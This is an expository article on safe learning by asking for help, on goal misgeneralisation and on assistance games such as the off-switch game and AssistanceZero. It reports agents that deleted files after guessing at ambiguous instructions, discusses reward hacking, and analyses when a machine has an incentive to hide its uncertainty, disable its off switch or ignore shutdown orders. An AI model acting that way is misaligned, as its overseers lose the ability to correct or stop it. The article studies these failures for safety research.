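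$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

The agent never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor's demonstrations. It therefore needs some way to apply a demonstration to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation", which means that an action the mentor would take in a similar situation x′ is almost as safe in x as the mentor's action there:

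$$|\mu_t(x, m(x)) - \mu_t(x, m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Here L is a constant and the right-hand side grows with the distance between the situations. The other main assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a class the agent knows, and that this class is simple enough to learn by standard methods.

The algorithm keeps a weighted set of possible mentor policies. Occasionally, at random times, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of policies that predicted the wrong action. At other steps it picks a policy according to the weights and looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor took the action that this policy recommends. If it finds one close enough, it takes that action, and otherwise it asks the mentor. Errors are rare because the algorithm learns the weights, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm each error can do.

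As T grows, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks fall to zero. But the guaranteed fall can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe a situation and all situations lie within a fixed region, the limit on the share of steps with questions shrinks roughly as

$$T^{-1/(4n+2)}$$

Halving this limit takes about 64 times as many steps for n = 1 and about 4 trillion times as many for n = 10. Real agents might do better than this worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

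Plaut and colleagues show that the restriction on the mentor's policy is necessary. Without it, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections and lets the right action in each be independent of the others. The agent never asks about most of the sections, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

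*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) extends the positive result to tasks in which actions permanently change later situations. These tasks are closer to the tree-chopping case. Plaut acknowledges that the algorithm has to measure the similarity of situations perfectly, which is unrealistic. In CoinRun, a suitable measure would have to treat a level with a displaced coin as unfamiliar even though only a few pixels have changed, and the anomaly detectors failed to do so.

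### Would a misaligned agent ask?

A system that already pursues the wrong goal might have a reason to conceal its uncertainty, because an honest question could lead people to stop or correct it. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. But in the agenda, asking for help is meant as part of training an aligned agent, not as a way to catch a misaligned one after deployment. Designers would make the agent uncertain about its objective from the start, so that it gains from asking.

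This answers the objection only if the training succeeds, which correct feedback alone cannot ensure. An agent can also fail to ask without concealing anything. The CoinRun agent, for example, had learned to run right, and it passed the coin without showing much uncertainty. A lack of questions is therefore poor evidence that an agent has the intended goal, whether or not it can deceive.

### Language-model agents

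For agents built on language models, an ambiguous instruction is a different problem from ambiguity about which goal training instilled. "Run the script" is ambiguous if the folder contains two scripts. An agent could ask which one the user means and still have learned to please the people who rate its work when its designers wanted it to help them. The user's request would give it no reason to ask about that. Researchers have mostly studied unclear instructions, and Plaut knew of no systematic study of goal misgeneralisation in language models. Tests with unclear instructions are still informative, because an agent that guesses when an instruction is plainly unclear is unlikely to stop when it has a subtler doubt about its own goal.

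Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested nine models that operate a desktop computer, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Thirty of their 90 tasks omitted important information or left it ambiguous. In one, an agent had to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contained two scripts. Agents often chose one by its file name without reading it, and deleted all the files. On these thirty tasks, the models set out to act on an unsupported assumption 74.0% of the time on average, and carried the action through 42.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4 set out to do so least often (56.7%), and DeepSeek-R1 most often (90.0%).

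The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked this behaviour, so the rates are not estimates of how often it occurs in everyday use. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. Across all 90 tasks, prompting agents to consider the context or to reflect before acting reduced the behaviour, but a substantial amount remained.

Later evidence from smaller open models is similar. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave models planning problems in which a user had stated only some of their goals, along with the plan the user expected, which held clues to the rest. None of the models asked a question unprompted, but this is weak evidence by itself because the first prompts requested an answer in a single step. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, found exactly the right hidden goals in 56% of the problems in one domain but only 15% in another.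 When the researchers told models to ask questions and had another language model answer as the user, performance improved greatly in some domains.

An agent that has nobody to ask can still quit its task. Plaut reports an experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) with 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as web browsers. A separate model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. A prompt that permitted the agent to quit raised average safety by 0.17 and lowered average helpfulness by 0.01. A more specific prompt told the agent to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information about its task or situation. That prompt raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

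The models could evidently recognise many risky situations once told what to look for. But the experiment did not include a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the gain may come from the general warning. The experiment also used only one benchmark.

Language models carry some information about their own uncertainty. In tests of 15 models on multiple-choice questions, Plaut and others found that the probability a model gave its chosen answer helped predict whether the answer was right. This held even for chat models, whose probabilities do not match their accuracy. A model that gives 0.9 to all its right answers and 0.8 to all its wrong ones is badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two would separate them perfectly, and the model could ask for help whenever its probability fell below it. However, the tests used questions with known answers, and a model could be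 confident about every fact and still have learned the wrong goal.

Training a model to ask more often does not guarantee that it asks for the right reason. Gopher's worked examples fit both "ask for any value that is missing" and "ask something before answering". The habit of asking misgeneralised, and Gopher needlessly asked "What's 6?" A fair test of an agent that asks for help therefore needs to include cases where no question is necessary, as when Trinh and colleagues compared requests with and without the coin.

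## Acting while the goal is uncertain, and assistance games

A system that has kept several possible goals and noticed that they conflict still has to decide what to do. It can combine the goals into one score and act on that, or hand the decision to a person. The flight assistant example is simple enough to work through both options by hand.

### Three rules for combining goals

In the invented test list, the cheap day flight scores −4 under the intended goal and 4 under the unintended one. The expensive night flight scores −12 and 11. Let p be the probability that the assistant gives to the unintended goal. If it averages the scores by probability, it gets

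$$\text{day} = -4(1-p) + 4p = 8p - 4, \qquad \text{night} = -12(1-p) + 11p = 23p - 12$$

The night flight wins when 15p exceeds 8, or when p is above about 53%. Alice's past choices don't change p, so whoever set the prior has in effect chosen the flight. The result also depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying all three weights of the unintended goal by ten doesn't change how it ranks any list of flights, but it lowers the threshold for p to about 10%.

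A worst-case rule needs no probabilities. It compares the flights by their lowest scores under any candidate goal, which are −4 for the day flight and −12 for the night flight, so it selects the day flight. But its choice depends on the arbitrary zero point of each goal's scale. Adding 20 to every score under the intended goal leaves that goal's rankings unchanged, but the lowest scores become 4 for the day flight and 8 for the night flight, so the rule now selects the night flight.

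The third common rule takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement, usually a multiple of the variance. The table compares all three rules for p = 0.6, with a penalty of 0.01 times the variance.

| Rule | Day flight | Night flight | Choice | Choice after adding 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.8 | 1.8 | night | night |
| Worst case | −4 | −12 | day | night |
| Average minus penalty | 0.65 | 0.53 | day | night |

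The penalty initially favours the day flight because its two scores are closer together. After the addition, the night flight's scores are closer together (8 and 11, compared with 16 and 4 for the day flight).

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* and conclude that cautious rules need a reference point, an option or average whose score is zero under every goal. The choice of reference then strongly affects the decision. If the reference is one of the available options, the worst-case rule picks it unless some other option is better under every goal, so the assistant books the day flight or the night flight, whichever is the reference. Even a natural choice of reference can lead to the wrong booking. If the reference is the night flight that Alice took in the first training list, the day flight's worst score is −5 and the expensive night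 flight's is −2, so the assistant books the expensive night flight.

### The same rules with reward models

Developers apply these rules to ensembles of reward models, where each member's score plays the part of a candidate goal. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are cases of one formula:

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

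The expectation is over the possible rewards r for one answer. The formula describes an adversary who can shift probability towards low rewards but incurs a penalty for doing so, scaled by β. As β grows, the adversary can shift less probability and the result approaches the average reward. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the minimum. If the rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, the result is exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

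Suppose eight reward models give an answer 10 points and two give it 0. The average is 8 and the variance 16. With β = 5, the formula gives 5.9 and the Gaussian shortcut gives 6.4. With β = 0.5, the formula gives 0.8 but the shortcut gives −8, lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut as a default, since ensembles are usually too small to estimate more than the mean and variance. With five members, even the variance has a typical error of about 71%. Their paper is a derivation with no experiments.

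None of this helps if the spread of scores is a poor guide to the error. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes this requirement explicit by assuming that the expected error in the reward is at most some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. Discounting rewards on that basis reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests that included small grid worlds and simulated robots. The assumption failed for the list-shaped answers that Eisenstein and colleagues found. The whole ensemble shared the error, so taking the minimum or penalising variance does little.

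### Caution about what training never covered

Inverse reward design applies the worst-case rule to a reward that a designer has written down. It treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and the evidence is only as good as the situations the designer had in mind. If r* is the intended reward, the method takes the probability that the designer writes r̃ to be

$$P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(k \cdot V(\tilde{r};\, r^*)\big)$$

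V is the intended reward a robot would earn by following r̃ in the training environment, and k represents how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over intended rewards.

In the test case, a robot crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer never thinks of lava, and the training map contains none. Every reward weight on lava leads to the same behaviour in training, so the posterior for that weight stays as wide as the prior. On a test map with 5% lava, a robot that plans for the worst plausible reward walks around the lava, while one that follows the written reward may walk straight through it.

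In another version, which is closer to CoinRun, two sensors agree about the terrain throughout training, but on lava one indicates grass and the other indicates the target. Rewards based on either sensor fit the training data equally well. The cautious robot goes to a target on which both sensors agree.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also removed the explicit lava feature and gave the robot 50 raw measurements per square. The robot still avoided lava reliably when the reward was a linear function of those measurements. It did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that had learned only dirt, grass and target. The classifier's labels are a non-linear function of the measurements, which made it harder for the robot to infer a reward that fitted the training behaviour and to estimate how uncertain that reward was. The researchers acknowledge that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot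 of gold just as it avoids lava, and they expected that the posterior would be better used for asking the designer questions. The method also needs a prior that includes a reward close to the intended one.

An agent can relax this kind of caution over time if it has a mentor to learn from. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent that assigns a probability to each of a countable set of world-models, which predict observations and rewards. The agent considers the most probable models that together cover a fixed share q of its belief, say 95%, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. It also samples one world-model and one model of its mentor. The mentor chooses the next action if the sampled mentor would earn more in the sampled world than this worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or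 if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. Their safety theorem applies to any event that has never happened and that the agent's models are complex enough to detect. For each such event, the agent has a second world-model, identical to the true one except that the reward is zero forever once the event occurs. No observation can refute this model before the event occurs. If q is high enough, the model stays in the set and the agent avoids the event, even if nobody has described it or recognised it as dangerous.

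The price is visible in the bound on the probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time:

$$\frac{1-q}{c\,w}$$

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model, and c is the prior of the zero-reward model divided by w. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, keeping the risk to 1% requires q = 99.99999%. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise w. But the agent avoids good unprecedented events as readily as bad ones. The true world-model must also be in its set, and the calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of models. The proof also assumes that the agent observes correct rewards on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. That removes the problem of the arbitrary zero, but a system whose rewards all fit two goals has less information than this.

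### Assistance games and the off switch

The rules so far add deferral to an agent that would otherwise act alone. An assistance game builds deferral into the agent's objective. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but the reward depends on a parameter that only the person knows. The machine has a prior over that parameter and learns about it from the person's actions. It gains from asking a question, or from waiting to see what the person does, whenever the information is worth the delay.

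Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use the smallest such game to ask when a machine would let a person stop it. The machine has an action in mind that is worth U to the person, and it is uncertain about U. It can act at once, which is worth E[U] on average. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait. A rational person allows the action if U is positive and otherwise presses the switch, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

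$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

Δ is never negative. For every value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, Δ is strictly positive.

The same formula applies to the flight assistant's choice. Let U be the gain from booking the night flight instead of the day flight. U is −8 under the intended goal and 7 under the unintended one. Adding 20 to every score under one goal does not change U. At even odds, asking Alice is worth 3.5 − max(−0.5, 0) = 3.5 points. If the assistant is wrongly 99% sure of the unintended goal, asking is worth only 6.93 − 6.85 = 0.08 points.

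The assistant therefore has the least incentive to ask when Alice most needs it to. Without asking, an assistant that considers both goals equally likely would book the day flight, which she wants. An assistant that is 99% sure of the wrong goal would book the night flight and leave her 8 points worse off. If an interruption counts as a loss of 0.1 points for her, the uncertain assistant still asks, but the overconfident one does not.

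Making the assistant as uncertain as possible about the goal would leave it unable to tell which proposals are worth making. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the assistant is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence justifies. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

### People make mistakes

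A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not give the toddler an off switch. The off-switch result needs a person whose decision is a good guide to U. For a person who sometimes errs, and a Gaussian belief about U with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{override})$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′ is how steeply this rises with U. The last factor is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Waiting is better for the machine if it is uncertain and the person responds to what is at stake. If the machine is confident and the person is erratic, ignoring the switch is better by the machine's own estimate.

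In the flight example, suppose Alice gives the wrong answer at some fixed rate. If the assistant is at even odds, asking her is worthwhile as long as she is wrong less than about 47% of the time. If it is 99% sure, the limit is about 1.1%. An assistant that is highly confident in the wrong goal would therefore decide not to ask just because people make ordinary careless mistakes.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove that a machine facing a fallible person will defer only if it is uncertain about that person's preferences. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned from 30 noisy choices. A machine that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while three machines that kept an approximate posterior sometimes deferred. In a later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean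 Utilities* (2025), they point out that the usual way of collecting preferences makes people look less reliable than they are. Someone who has to choose between two answers they cannot compare may choose differently the next time, and the machine mistakes this for error. They propose letting people decline to choose. They also propose giving shutdown orders absolute priority over the task, so that obeying them no longer depends on how much the machine expects to learn.

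### When nothing is left to learn

Even if the person is perfectly reliable, a machine loses its incentive to defer once it is no longer uncertain. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces this objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which directed it at Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the source of the off-switch result. A machine that is unsure what people want can let them correct it, but it may do better by its own standards if it studies them first. Once it has learned all it can, a shutdown order gives it no new information, so it has no reason to comply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged that if the person's decision is not the only source of information, the machine may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

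Defenders of assistance games reply that a machine with the right prior and an accurate model of human behaviour will end up knowing what people want, and then refusing a mistaken order does no harm. The dispute is then about whether the prior and the model are right. The objection applies only narrowly to goal misgeneralisation, because studying more of Alice's ambiguous choices never removes the assistant's uncertainty. The assistant becomes confident in the wrong goal only if its prior already strongly favoured that goal or if it misinterprets what Alice does.

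The 2022 essay illustrates the first possibility with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, so it has a reason to ask which colour people prefer but no reason to ask whether they want the paperclips.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a similar numerical example. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.) A parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its value is hidden from the machine. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the machine score the risky action as 2 + 52θ. This is at least 2 for either value of θ, so the machine takes the risky action regardless of the person's orders. In half of those cases (5% overall), θ is 1 and the person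 loses 50 points. This lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can add.

An off switch does not help, because the faulty machine rates continuing above being switched off under both values of θ. In the off-switch formula, U is positive under every candidate the machine has, so Δ is zero.

Hard-coding the machine to obey a shutdown order raises the expected value to 0.9, provided the machine cannot avoid the situations in which the switch works. If it can avoid them, the problem returns. Carey argues against making the machine uncertain about the sign as well, because it would then have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is not computationally feasible. He argues instead for a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that still works when the rest of the system contains serious errors.

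A wrong model of the person can have the same effect even when the intended goal is on the list. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only correct move for the person's shape, but for the other shape placing it at the side or on top is equally good. A robot that assumes the person is simply building, without considering that the robot is watching, doubles the odds of the correct shape when it sees a side placement. If it began more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, it still thinks that shape is more likely, so it places its own block on top and completes it. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and completes the same wrong shape, so no move by the person can prevent it.

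The remedy is for the robot to assume that people choose moves partly to inform it. It then treats a side placement as a deliberate signal and revises its estimate of the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in a class of games where one move can reveal the goal, and confirm it in the block-building task.

### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to a version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions. The pair gains one point for each correct change to a block and loses one for each wrong change.

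A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm failed here because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. One part of its network predicts which type of block belongs in each cell, and another predicts what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, uses both predictions to plan.

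Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated builder. To make the builder, they recorded 18 building sessions by five people, trained a network to imitate them, and added planning so that it built at a human pace. The table compares this assistant with one trained to imitate a human helper. The first two columns of figures come from tests with the simulated builder, and the ratings come from real participants.

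| Assistant | Share of house built by assistant | Actions by simulated builder | Helpfulness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Trained by imitation | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others. This is strong evidence that a machine can work with a very large set of possible goals and act usefully before it has identified the right one, at least where a mistake affects only one block.

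### Can the assistant itself misgeneralise?

AssistanceZero's uncertainty is the output of a trained network, so the question Langosco and colleagues asked about CoinRun also applies to it. Its training reward was correct, since it compared each block with the actual plan, but all the plans were houses from one data set. The goals "help this person build what they want" and "turn whatever is there into a typical house" would therefore have led to much the same actions in training. The assistant's responses to corrections suggest that it learned the first goal, but the participants were building houses too. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same data set. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the goal predictor tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, and added a term to the training loss to counter this.

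The error could also enter through the simulated person. An assistant trained with that simulation learns what it means when those five people break a block. Someone who breaks a correct block to reach the space behind it could mislead the assistant into removing the rest of the wall.

In an assistance game, the designer no longer has to settle on one goal, but training still has to produce the right range of possible goals and the right way of interpreting people. The assistant can learn a range or an interpretation that fits all the training data and fails later. A misgeneralised assistant may also keep asking questions and accepting corrections within the range it learned, which would make the fault harder to notice than in an agent that never asks.

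Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and because the judge knows the task, it would gain little from fooling the user. However, it would learn about people only from a model's imitation of them. Researchers could already test for misgeneralisation directly by giving the Minecraft assistant to people building bridges, or houses deliberately left without a roof, and counting how often it adds what they left out.
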